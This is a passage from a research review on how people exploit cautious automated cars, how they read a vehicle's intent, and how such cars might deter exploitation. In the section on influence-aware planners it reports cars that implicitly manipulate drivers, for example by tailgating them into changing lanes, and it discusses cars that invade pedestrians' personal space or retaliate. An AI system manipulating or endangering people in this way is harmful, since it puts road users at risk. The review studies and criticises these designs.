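The model measures how bad a collision is in seconds of delay, and the estimates vary enormously with the set-up. When Camara and Fox tracked pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory, they estimated that people treated a collision as about as bad as a 3-second delay. In virtual reality, where a car could run people over without hurting them, the estimate was close to infinite. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, report the first test with a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed 20 times in front of a small automated car, which played sequential chicken with a collision set as equal to a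 100-second delay. The car moved at 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them in proportion. The chance that a volunteer had yielded rose with closeness much as the model predicts, and the best-fitting estimate for the volunteers was again 3 seconds.

At that speed a collision would hardly hurt, and the volunteers knew that an operator on board could stop the car. Soni and Fox suggest that the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of a near miss. Three volunteers forced an emergency stop, and all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Like the pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model, they took advantage of a brake they expected to work every time.

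### Threats short of a collision

In the model, the machine can also deter pedestrians with something milder than a collision, such as a near pass, if it does this more often than it would need to hit them. A pedestrian who is nearly hit still gets the 10-point benefit of crossing, so the expected penalty has to exceed 10 points. A penalty of 20 would have to follow more than half of crossings, and a penalty of 5 would not be enough even if it followed every one.

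Camara and Fox mention horns, jets of water and public humiliation, but chose to study the invasion of personal space. They distinguish three zones in front of an approaching car. In the furthest, the pedestrian can still get out of the way. In the middle one, the car can still brake, but the pedestrian can no longer escape and has to trust it. In the closest, nobody can prevent a crash. A car that drives into the middle zone to make someone uncomfortable relies on its brakes and sensors to keep that person safe. The legal position is also unclear, and Camara and Fox found almost no precedent for engineers designing a system to inflict even small harms on the public.

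*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested a gentler threat, lost time, in an online game with 55 paid participants. Each drove a car over a one-lane bridge 20 times while an automated car approached from the other side. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, less one cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the automated car reversed off the bridge whenever a participant drove onto it out of turn. In the other group, it also honked as it reversed, then blocked the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round, which cut the participant's pay for that round to about 2 cents.

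All 16 people in the control group who pushed in once did so again, compared with 17 of 31 in the group that faced retaliation. One participant said the car "went agonizingly slow" after being pushed aside, which wiped out the gain. The effect of the delay cannot be separated from that of the horn, though participants' comments pointed to the delay. Every participant also faced the same opponent 20 times in a row, whereas a driver who pushes in on a real road will probably not meet that car again. A car that blocks a bridge also delays everyone behind the offender. An operator whose cars all behaved alike might still acquire a reputation.

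### Cutting in front of automated cars

*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models how traffic on a whole road changes when drivers know that automated cars will yield. The model starts with one human driver who wants to move into the next lane, in front of either an automated car or another human driver. The driver values speed, dislikes effort and is heavily penalized if the car behind comes too close. Song assumes that the driver is certain an automated car will brake to restore its safe gap, but expects a human to hold speed and insist on the right of way. The penalty therefore nearly disappears in front of an automated car, and the driver accepts a smaller gap.

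Song calls the range of gaps in which this matters the exploitation window, but defines it in two ways. In words, it covers gaps where a driver would cut in on an automated car but not on a human. Song's simulated driver accepted 12 m in front of an automated car and needed about 23 m in front of a human, so this window runs from 12 to 23 m. The formula uses a wider one, which extends up to the gap that a driver would need for an ordinary lane change that makes nobody brake:

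$$P_{\text{exploit}} = e^{-\lambda g_{\text{cut}}} - e^{-\lambda g_{\text{reg}}}$$

- $g_{\text{cut}}$ is the smallest gap, in metres, that a driver will take in front of an automated car.
- $g_{\text{reg}}$ is the smallest gap for an ordinary lane change.
- $\lambda$ is one divided by the average gap, so its unit is "per metre".

The result is the chance that a randomly chosen gap falls between the two thresholds, assuming that gaps follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. With an average gap of 20 m (40 cars per kilometre of lane if cars are 5 m long) and thresholds of 20 m and 30 m, the chance is $e^{-1} - e^{-1.5}$, or about 14%. The thresholds in Song's traffic simulation, 10 m and 30 m, raise it to 38%. The window from 12 to 23 m would give 23%.

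To estimate the effect on traffic flow, Song multiplies this chance by the share of human drivers and the share of automated cars, a product that is largest when the two shares are equal. Each forced cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds, against 2 for an ordinary lane change, and the model treats the disturbance as extra cars on the road. With half the cars automated, the road's capacity falls from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour, or 7%. In heavy traffic, a queue reaches the start of the simulated road after about 400 seconds instead of 600. Capacity is lowest when about 45% of cars are automated, and exceeds that of all-human traffic only when more than 85% are.

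These figures depend on assumptions that nobody has checked against real traffic. The loss is about 1% if a cut-in disturbs traffic for 5 seconds and about 9% if it does so for 25 seconds. The all-human traffic used for comparison contains no forced cut-ins, although Song's simulated driver would cut in on a human at 23 m, well below the 30 m of an ordinary lane change. Some of the 7% loss would therefore occur without automated cars. The formula also treats the gap in front of an automated car as random, although the car's software sets it. The proof that exploitation must occur assumes that drivers accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars, which is most of what it is meant to establish.

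Song suggests that where cut-ins are common, automated cars could remove the opportunity for them by following at less than 12 m. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 12 m in 0.8 seconds. That distance is less than half the 27.8 m that RSS required in the earlier example.

### Planners that count on the human to react

Song's driver takes advantage of a car whose reaction is predictable. An automated car can do the same to a human. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that cars which merely predict where others will go and stay out of their way end up defensive and hard to read. Their planner takes into account that its own movements change what a human driver does next. It works in two steps, which *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) explains. For each manoeuvre $u_A$ that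 the car could make, the planner calculates the human's best response, and then it chooses the manoeuvre that turns out best for the car:

$$u_H^*(u_A) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_A, u_H), \qquad u_A^* = \arg\max_{u_A} R_A\big(u_A, u_H^*(u_A)\big)$$

$R_A$ and $R_H$ are the rewards of the car and the human, which include making progress and avoiding a crash. The model assumes that the human treats the car's movement as fixed and chooses the response that maximizes $R_H$. This simplification avoids an endless regress in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), which uses the same scheme, acknowledges that such a car can implicitly manipulate the human driver.

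The method lets a car merge into dense traffic, where RSS fails. It predicts that when the car edges into a lane, the driver behind will slow, because slowing is that driver's best response. But the same calculation can recommend aggressive driving. The later planner in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) found strategies that include tailgating a human driver until they change lanes.

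A planner like this puts the car in the position of Millard-Ball's pedestrian, who steps out because the other side will surely yield. Suppose the car gains 5 by nosing in if the driver slows and loses 100 if the driver does not. The car gains on average only if the chance of the driver not slowing is below 5/105, or 4.8%. If the planner models only attentive drivers, it sets that chance to zero, even when the driver is reading a message.

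*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measured the danger in simulations of a car with a safety controller that overrides the planner when a crash threatens. One version of the controller relied entirely on the game model and guarded only against reactions that were likely under that model. When the car merged into a roundabout near a distracted driver who kept the same speed and steering, it crashed in 25% of runs.

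A second version kept checking whether the driver was behaving as the model predicted. It assumed that people choose an action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the action's reward and $\beta$ measures how closely the person follows the model. If slowing earns one more unit of reward than holding speed, a $\beta$ of 20 makes slowing hundreds of millions of times as likely, while a $\beta$ of 0.1 makes it 1.1 times as likely. When a driver fails to slow, the controller quickly lowers its estimate of $\beta$ and prepares for anything the driver might do. This version had no crashes with the distracted driver and intervened about as often as a controller that always assumes the worst. With drivers who followed the model, it intervened a fifth as often as the worst-case controller. Tian and colleagues simulated only a few kinds of driver, and a real driver who slows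 at first and then looks down at a phone would give the controller less warning.

### Are people selfish, informed and consistent?

Nearly all of these models assume that people care only about time and safety, know how the machine will behave, and always choose accordingly.

The assumption that people are selfish fits many of them but not all. About 15% of Cooper and colleagues' participants never pushed in, although doing so would have earned them more. Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, which means that many of those who pushed in did so while thinking it unfair. Participants were anonymous and faced a car on a screen, with a few cents at stake each time.

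The assumption that people are informed is harder to defend. The car in the table has to carry out its threat only 0.1% of the time, but more than a third of people who met such a car 1,000 times would never see it do so. They would have to hear about it from the news or from a victim. Even common behaviour takes time to learn. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies an automated car that meets the same left-turning driver repeatedly. The driver earns 2 for stopping and finishing the turn in time, 1 for turning without stopping, and nothing for being too late. A driver who stops will be late if the car goes first, so stopping is the better choice only if the car goes first less than half the time.

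The car would gain most by going first almost half the time. But if it goes first 45% of the time, a driver who judges by five encounters has a 41% chance of seeing it go first in three or more of them and concluding that stopping is not worthwhile. If both then go, the car has to make an emergency stop. At 25%, which is roughly what the strategy in the paper amounts to, the chance of that mistake is 10%. For people to respond to the car's policy, it may have to be one that gains the car less but is easier to learn.

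Other people have not noticed the machine. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes a robot that estimates from a person's movements whether they are aware of the danger, and plans differently for those who are not. This accounts for distracted walkers, but it also gives other walkers a reason to pretend to be distracted.

The assumption that people behave consistently holds up worst. In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) connected a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians could meet in pairs, 40 times each, with and without a zebra crossing. Both were told to imagine being late for an important meeting. Their behaviour varied widely from pair to pair and did not match the Nash equilibrium. A model in which people build up a preference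 gradually, by sampling what the other might do, cut the error in predicting who went first by about 70% compared with a standard game model. This somewhat overstates the benefit of modelling gradual preference, because the new model also had better payoffs, including one for who had the right of way. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), people who built a tower of cups with a robot finished faster and more safely when the robot's model allowed for how people misjudge risk.

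Misjudged risk matters particularly in crosswalk chicken, where a pedestrian's decision depends on whether they think the danger is above or below one in a thousand. Someone who overestimates small risks would keep waiting even though the car always stops. However, the pedestrians in Kalantari and colleagues' study had to guess what human drivers would do next, and they would have much less to guess about with a machine that followed a fixed and well-known rule.

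## Experiments on whether people take advantage of cautious machines

Game models predict that people will push in front of a machine once they expect it to yield. Experimenters can test this by putting people in the same situation with a machine and with a human, and asking what they expect each to do. Games played for money make choices and expectations easy to record, but the players don't risk injury.

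### One-off games against a human or an AI

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each person played one game once, for a bonus of up to $2, and knew whether the partner was an anonymous human or an AI agent. The agent cooperated about as often as human players had in the same game. Earlier studies had found that people cooperate less with machines, and the paper compares two explanations. People might expect a machine to be selfish and protect themselves against it, or expect it to cooperate and take advantage.

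The Trust game separates these explanations most clearly. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate by leaving the decision to the second player. The second player can choose 70 points for each of them, or take 100 and leave the first player nothing. The second player already knows that the partner has cooperated, so distrust can't explain taking the 100 points. Three-quarters of second players shared with a human, but only a third shared with an AI. Before they learned what the partner had done, 79% had expected a human to cooperate and 83% had expected an AI to.

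The game of chicken comes closest to a meeting on the road. Both players choose at the same time, and they get 70 points each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting (refusing to cooperate) scores more whatever the other side does, yet two cooperators score more than two defectors. In both games people cooperated less with the AI than with a human, by 13 percentage points, although their predictions of what each would do did not differ significantly.

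| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (final decision) | 43% | 22% |

The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply enjoy beating a machine. A player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. Defecting would put the player ahead of the partner but earn the player less money than cooperating. Cooperation with human and AI partners did not differ significantly in this game, so people cooperated less with AI partners mainly when defecting earned them more.

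Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to see how people respond to kindness. The first player passes the decision to a partner, who can pass it back, risking a loss with nothing extra to gain. If the partner does, the first player either splits the money or keeps it all. With an AI partner, 11 of 51 people split the money, compared with 21 of 49 with a human partner. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI.

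When Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust and chicken games with new descriptions of the AI, the Trust result replicated. In chicken, more people gave way to the AI than before. The researchers attributed this partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to people being more careful in general during the Covid pandemic. The effect is therefore least certain in chicken, the game that most resembles traffic.

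LMU Munich's press release, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), extended the result to traffic, stating that drivers who make way for other people would refuse to do so for self-driving cars. The data do not support that, since nobody in the experiments drove anything and 56% of people gave way to the AI in the game of chicken. The AI also copied the choices of human players, so it defected about as often as they did. A car known to brake for everybody would be more tempting to exploit.

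### The same games in Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier study. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated about equally with humans and AI agents (41% and 42%). In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players shared with a human and 56% with an AI. This gap was four times as large in the United States.

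Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done so, averaging 2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The paper describes exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, which slightly overstates its results. The ten-point gap in the Trust game is not statistically significant, but there were so few second players that the true gap could still be fairly large. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is much stronger, at least for the Trust game. However, the two samples came from different online labour markets at different times. The Japanese data were collected in the summer of 2021, during the pandemic, which the researchers had suspected of making Americans more cooperative.

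The comparison gives car makers a reason not to treat exploitation as a fixed human trait. A car that people exploit in one country might get more courtesy in another. However, neither game is the game of chicken, and the study included no observations of traffic.

### Partners that talk and retaliate

Large language models let chatbots bargain in ordinary speech, but this doesn't automatically make people treat them better. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that in all five of its games, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI.

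In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round and a short exchange of messages before each choice. The language-model agents were either cooperative, and always kept their promises; selfish, and usually broke them; or fair, and usually kept them but slightly favoured their own interest. People who knew they were playing a machine cooperated with the fair agent about as much as with humans, but significantly less with the agent that always cooperated.

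People cooperated most with the agents that occasionally broke a promise. This resembles the result in sequential chicken, where a player who is certain to yield loses out. The evidence is weaker than it looks because Wang and colleagues did not vary the rate of broken promises on its own. The three agents also talked differently, and people judged some of them more intelligent than others.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) had people play the same partner repeatedly. Most of the 234 participants played seven Prisoner's Dilemma games against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after every round. Without a chat, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before the game raised that to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with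 a human partner, though the difference had faded by the last three games.

The payoffs help to explain why so few people exploited the AI. Two players who both cooperate earn 30 points each per round, or 150 over an average game of five rounds. GPT-5.2 played roughly tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. Someone who always defected against tit-for-tat would earn 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one, for a total of 105, which is less than they would earn by cooperating. Against a partner who never retaliated, the same person would earn 37 points every round, or 185 in total.

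Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs who played without talking, so they could not test whether people treat a silent machine worse than a silent human. The silent condition is more relevant to traffic, since drivers can rarely talk to each other.

Some people do return unconditional cooperation. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), participants played many rounds with a programmed partner that they believed to be either a bot or a human. A partner that always cooperated more than doubled the odds that a participant would cooperate, compared with one that chose at random, and was nearly as effective as one that played tit-for-tat.

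### When cars swerve by themselves

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had people play the game of chicken with small robot cars on a physical road. They recruited 300 people online and paired them up. Each person drove a car by remote control, using the view from its camera, along a single road towards their partner's car. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%, and the bonus for each of ten rounds, up to $1.50, shrank with every second. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

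Some pairs drove without assistance. Others had automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it got close to an obstacle, or automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment. A fourth group had both. The two drivers in a pair always had the same system and knew it.

With manual driving and no messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6%, probably because it gave people time to coordinate. Automatic steering cut it to 4.7%. Pairs who could send messages took turns giving way in 24.7% of rounds when they drove manually and in 32.0% with automatic braking. With automatic steering, nobody took turns, with or without messages.

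A change in the payoffs explains much of this. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run, 6 for swerving by hand, and 0 for a head-on crash. Each driver then has a reason to swerve if the other won't. But if the car swerves by itself at the last moment and its driver still gets 7, going straight yields either 10 or 7, so the driver no longer has any reason to swerve by hand.

The payoffs do not fully explain how people behaved, however. In cars with both systems, the automatic stop and swerve took so long that pairs would have earned most by taking turns, yet they did so in only 5.3% of rounds. People who lost automatic steering halfway through also kept giving way as rarely as before. That part of the experiment had only 15 pairs, so a modest return to giving way could have gone unnoticed.

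Shirado and colleagues tested how people treat each other when a machine guarantees that they won't hit each other head-on. A human controlled each car, so nobody took advantage of a machine. The habit of taking turns largely disappeared, but drivers with automatic steering and messages earned about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for manual drivers with messages.

### Turning across the path of an automated car

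There is some evidence that drivers exploit technical advantages they believe automated cars have, such as quick braking. Their decisions in the moment also depend on how the car moves. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this with 19 people in a driving simulator. In each trial, the driver waited behind a truck to turn left. The truck pulled away and revealed an oncoming automated car with empty front seats, 80 m away and either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds from the junction. The automated car had the right of way, and the driver could turn before it or wait.

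Over the next couple of seconds, the car kept its speed, slowed steadily, sped up steadily, slowed briefly and recovered, or sped up briefly and then dropped back. Across 3,800 decisions, people were more likely to turn when the car slowed steadily and less likely when it sped up steadily, as one would expect. Brief slowing also raised the odds of turning, by about 65%. Brief speeding-up had no detectable effect.

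The slowdown made waiting drivers strikingly more willing to go, given how little time the car lost. The car braked at 4 m/s² for one second and accelerated at the same rate for another, which put it 4 m behind where it would have been, or less than a quarter of a second at 17.8 m/s. But halfway through the manoeuvre, a driver judging by the car's current speed would have thought it 4.3 seconds away, against 3.2 seconds if it had not slowed. An automated car that slows briefly because it is unsure about a waiting driver may therefore give away a priority it meant to keep, and it cannot win that priority back with a similar burst of speed.

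Zgonnikov and colleagues did not include a human-driven car, so the experiment cannot show that people treat automated cars differently. Drivers might well have responded in the same way to a human who slowed. The 19 participants were also all between 22 and 28 years old, and 16 were men.

### Cyclists who have the right of way

The largest road experiment is evidence against exploitation. In *Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections*, Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker (2020) showed 1,009 regular cyclists in the Netherlands short animations from a cyclist's viewpoint. In each one, the cyclist approached a junction where road markings gave them priority over a car coming from another road. The animation stopped shortly before the cyclist or the car would have to brake, and the participant chose whether to slow down or keep cycling.

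Every participant saw five junctions with three kinds of car: an ordinary one, an automated one with a rotating sensor on its roof, and the same automated car with the word "GO" in green on a roof display. All three approached at the same speed. Participants slowed down most often for the automated car without the display and least often for the one with it.

The cyclists had the right of way, so cycling on would not have been exploitation. The experiment measured whether people trust a car to respect that right. Participants trusted the human driver more than the automated car, unless the automated car signalled that it would stop. The ordinary car gave no such signal, so the study does not show whether participants would have trusted a human driver with a "GO" sign as much.

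Participants only stated what they would do, and a wrong answer cost them nothing.

### Pedestrians in virtual reality and on a closed road

*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) found that people pushed in front of automated cars, and it also offers a reason. In the experiment, 36 people delivered pizzas across a busy virtual street, mostly for one or two points per delivery. They could step into a gap of about three seconds in front of the next car or wait until the road was clear. In half of the deliveries, they had to step out to earn the second point.

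Participants knew that an automated car would always stop for them. They could ask a human driver to stop, with a gesture and a button, but the driver might ignore them, and did so half the time. Based on 860 decisions, the estimated probability that a participant would step out was 73% in front of an automated car and 26% in front of a human-driven one.

Şahin and colleagues then compared only decisions with the same risk, leaving out those where participants had to guess whether a human driver would stop. The rates were nearly identical, at 71% for automated cars and 72% for human-driven ones. People seem to have responded to the certainty that the car would brake, not to the absence of a driver. This comparison is less reliable than the first because it excludes decisions partly based on what participants had done, so the people who remain in the two groups may differ.

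The presence of other people also affected whether participants stepped out. A virtual police officer, who sometimes sent participants back without points, reduced the probability of stepping out from 38% to 16%. Another pedestrian who walked into the road raised it to 74%, but that pedestrian also stopped the traffic, so participants could follow. A mother waiting with a child made no overall difference.

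Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017), in *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared pedestrians' responses to an apparently automated car and an ordinary car on a closed road. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a person secretly does the work of the supposed machine. A fake driver sat behind the wheel, in some trials reading a newspaper, while the passenger steered with a joystick. Some versions of the car also carried signs. Most participants believed that the car drove itself at least some of the time, but neither the smallest gap they would accept in front of it nor the stress they reported differed significantly from the results with the ordinary car.

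Virtual-reality experiments that do not promise people a safe crossing have mostly found that pedestrians are more cautious around automated cars than human-driven ones, or that they behave no differently. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2023) describes a Dutch study by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues. When a slow vehicle was four seconds away, more than half of the participants crossed in front of a human driver, while most refused to cross in front of an automated car, but the type of vehicle made no significant difference in the full statistical analysis. Şahin and colleagues mention another virtual-reality experiment, with 180 people, in which pedestrians waited longer before crossing when the traffic included automated cars.

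Hulse points out that a Canadian experiment that seemed to show the opposite gave participants priority over the automated cars but not over the human drivers, so the two situations were not comparable.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments gave people different reasons to think that a machine would yield. Şahin and colleagues told participants that the car would yield, to simulate pedestrians who have lived with such cars for years. A driver reading a newspaper suggests that the car drives itself, but not that it will stop, and many people doubt that it will. The 267 people who answered Hulse's survey did not think pedestrians were any less vulnerable around automated vehicles. In the Dutch cycling experiment, participants who had first watched a film criticising automated cars slowed down for them more often than those who had watched a favourable one.

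Being able to recognise an automated car can therefore make people more careful. In Millard-Ball's argument it makes them bolder, but only because they already know how the car will behave. Most experiments last less than an hour and test people before they have learned this. But some people learn quickly. Şahin and colleagues report that a few teenagers in the 180-person experiment noticed that the virtual cars reacted to them and began stepping back and forth on the road to play with them.

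Repeated encounters also change the consequences of exploitation. In the language-model games, people who met the same partner again faced its retaliation. On a road, a driver can learn how a whole fleet behaves, but each car normally has no information about that driver's past behavior. The driver's position is therefore similar to that of the player who earned 185 points by defecting against a partner who never retaliated.

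People in these experiments also had much less to lose than someone stepping in front of a car. In Karpus and colleagues' version of chicken, the worst outcome was a missed bonus. Şahin and colleagues tried to make virtual death matter more by telling participants, falsely, that it would end the experiment and lose them the extra payment. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this problem with 240 people, who drove either physical robot cars or virtual copies of them. Those with physical cars communicated more and were more willing to return a favour, so virtual experiments may make people look more selfish than they are. When the physical cars had automatic steering, however, the effect of the steering outweighed the effect of using physical cars.

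Guilt can affect people's choices only if there is somebody to wrong. Participants in the money games took real earnings from a real person, or from an AI that had no use for the money. In virtual reality, the "human" driver is as much a program as the automated car. The equal-risk result in the pizza experiment therefore does not show that guilt is unimportant on a street, where a human driver is visibly annoyed and a driverless car may be empty. A driverless car may also carry a passenger who is late for work, and if people think of that passenger, they may exploit the car less than participants exploited the AI in the games. Karpus and colleagues note that researchers still need to study machines whose gains and losses matter to a particular person.

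What people say about automated cars does not reliably predict how they cross the road. Most of Rodríguez Palmeiro's participants noticed the newspaper or the signs and reported being influenced by them, yet the gaps they accepted hardly changed. Vlakveld and colleagues suggest that crossing a road is so routine that pedestrians apply their usual gap to any car, whatever they feel about it. If so, people would start exploiting automated cars on real roads only when their routines changed, and a single afternoon on a closed road would be too short to observe this.

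## Experiments on whether people can read a machine's intention

People can benefit from a cautious machine, or take advantage of it, only if they can tell what it is about to do. They judge this mostly from its movement. Researchers have tested which movements people interpret correctly, whether an empty driver's seat confuses them, and whether lights on the outside of a car help.

### Legible and predictable movement

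Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, proposed mathematical models of legibility and predictability and found that the two can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain that legibility depends on inferring the goal from part of a movement, while predictability depends on inferring the expected movement from a known goal. The paper compares the difference to handwriting. People write more clearly for others than for themselves, so a friend who opened somebody's diary would not expect their neatest writing.

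The model assumes that observers expect a machine to move efficiently, meaning at the lowest cost, where the cost might be the length of the path. The most predictable movement is then the cheapest one. To infer the goal of an unfinished movement, the observer works out how wasteful it would be as a way of reaching each possible goal:

$$P(G \mid \text{movement so far}) \;\propto\; P(G)\; e^{-\left[\,C + V_G(\text{now}) - V_G(\text{start})\,\right]}$$

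- $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought goal $G$ was before anything moved.
- $C$ is the cost of the movement so far.
- $V_G$ is the cost of the cheapest route to $G$ from a given position.

The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching $G$ via the movement seen so far, compared with going straight there. A movement's legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, weighted towards the early moments.

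Suppose a robot hand reaches for one of two bottles. Both are 50 cm ahead, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the robot is going to pick up the right-hand one. An observer initially considers both bottles equally likely and applies a penalty of 0.2 per centimetre of path. Halfway along the straight path to the right-hand bottle, the hand is 5 cm to the right. Reaching the left-hand bottle from there would require a detour of only 3.7 cm, so the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 68%. If the hand instead bends outwards and is 12 cm to the right at the halfway point, the detour is 10 cm for the left-hand bottle and 1.8 cm for the right-hand one, and the probability rises to 84%. The bent path is more legible but less predictable, because an observer who knew the target would expect the hand to go straight to it.

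Pedestrians can easily read early braking for the same reason. A driver who meant to carry on would lose time by braking hard, so hard braking is strong evidence that the driver will yield. Slowing slightly is consistent with either intention.

The researchers tested the difference on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person. Each reached for one of two objects, by either a direct or an exaggerated path. Some participants imagined the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Direct paths scored 0.8 points higher on average. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a combined measure of speed and correctness, exaggerated paths scored 6.75, direct paths 5.73 and random guessing 2.5. Both effects were small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's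 answers.

HERB was an exception, because people found its direct path no more predictable than the exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and each gave a different answer. One expected it to swing wide because its hand looked big enough to knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. So a designer can't assume that people share the designer's idea of an efficient movement. Cars are probably easier to predict than robot arms, because most people have watched cars slow down all their lives.

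Exaggeration also stops helping beyond a certain point. In the model, bending the path further always makes the wrong goal less likely, so the best path can bend outwards without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a maximum cost for the path and tested seven values on 297 people. Legibility improved up to a maximum of 40 and then levelled off. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident about the goal when the maximum was 320 than when it was 40, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. If there are three objects in a row, exaggeration cannot help with the middle one, because any bend suggests one of its neighbours.

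### Braking early and stopping short

*Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent* (Sripada, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reviews studies of vehicle movement as a signal of intent. Risto and colleagues (2017) watched drivers and pedestrians on real roads. Pedestrians felt comfortable crossing when the driver began braking early, slowed down a lot and stopped well short of the crossing. Dietrich and colleagues (2019) found that pedestrians started to cross sooner when a car braked hard and early than when it braked at a constant rate.

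Dietrich and colleagues also altered how the car's nose dipped as it braked. In some versions the dip was larger than normal, and in others it came before the braking. These changes had little effect on when people crossed, and participants disliked them because they expected the dip to match the braking. As with the robot paths, exaggeration seems to have made the movement look wrong without making its purpose clearer.

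One drawback of early braking is that people are slow to notice it. In a study by Ackermann and colleagues (2019), also reviewed by Sripada, participants took an average of about 2.5 seconds to notice that a car at 40 km/h was braking at 3.4 m/s². By then such a car has slowed to about 9 km/h. People noticed sooner when the car was slow and braked hard and late, but they are uncomfortable crossing in front of a car that brakes late. Pedestrians also accepted shorter time gaps in front of cars at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, apparently because they overestimated how long the faster cars would take to reach them (Petzoldt, 2014).

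Merat and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in which participants waited for one vehicle to pass and could then cross in front of a second, which sometimes slowed down. When it did, 51% of crossings began before it started to slow, 31% after it had stopped and only 18% while it was slowing. The people who crossed early presumably thought the gap was big enough anyway, so a clearer signal would mostly help those who waited for the vehicle to stop.

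### Moving sideways within the lane

Drivers already use sideways movement to show their intentions. In the driving data that Lee et al. (2023) analysed, most drivers who changed lanes began by either indicating or drifting. When Fuest and colleagues (2018) asked drivers to show a pedestrian that they were not going to stop, most moved about half a metre away from the pedestrian within their lane.

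Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021), in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, tested whether an automated car could drift to one side to signal that it would or would not yield. They showed 1,104 people online videos of a car with an empty driver's seat approaching at about 40 km/h. The car drifted 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 m to one side, or not at all, and either braked and stopped 8.5 m away or drove on. For half of the participants, drifting towards them meant the car would yield and drifting away meant it would not. For the other half, the meanings were reversed. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross.

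When the car drifted towards participants to show that it was yielding, more of them felt safe to cross, and the effect grew with the size of the drift. Drifting away to show yielding had no clear effect. Sripada's smaller pilot study of 638 people had produced a weaker version of this result. The difference between drifts of 0.4 m and 1.2 m was statistically significant only among people who had been warned that the car would drift. For them, 1.2 m worked better when the car yielded by drifting towards them, and 0.4 m worked better when it yielded by drifting away.

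Even with the most effective combination of signals in the larger study, an early 1.2 m drift towards the participant with the indicator flashing, only 42% of participants were holding down the key during a one-second period while the car was braking. The indicator flashed as often on cars that drove on as on cars that stopped, but participants still took it as a sign of yielding, perhaps because drivers use it when they pull over to park.

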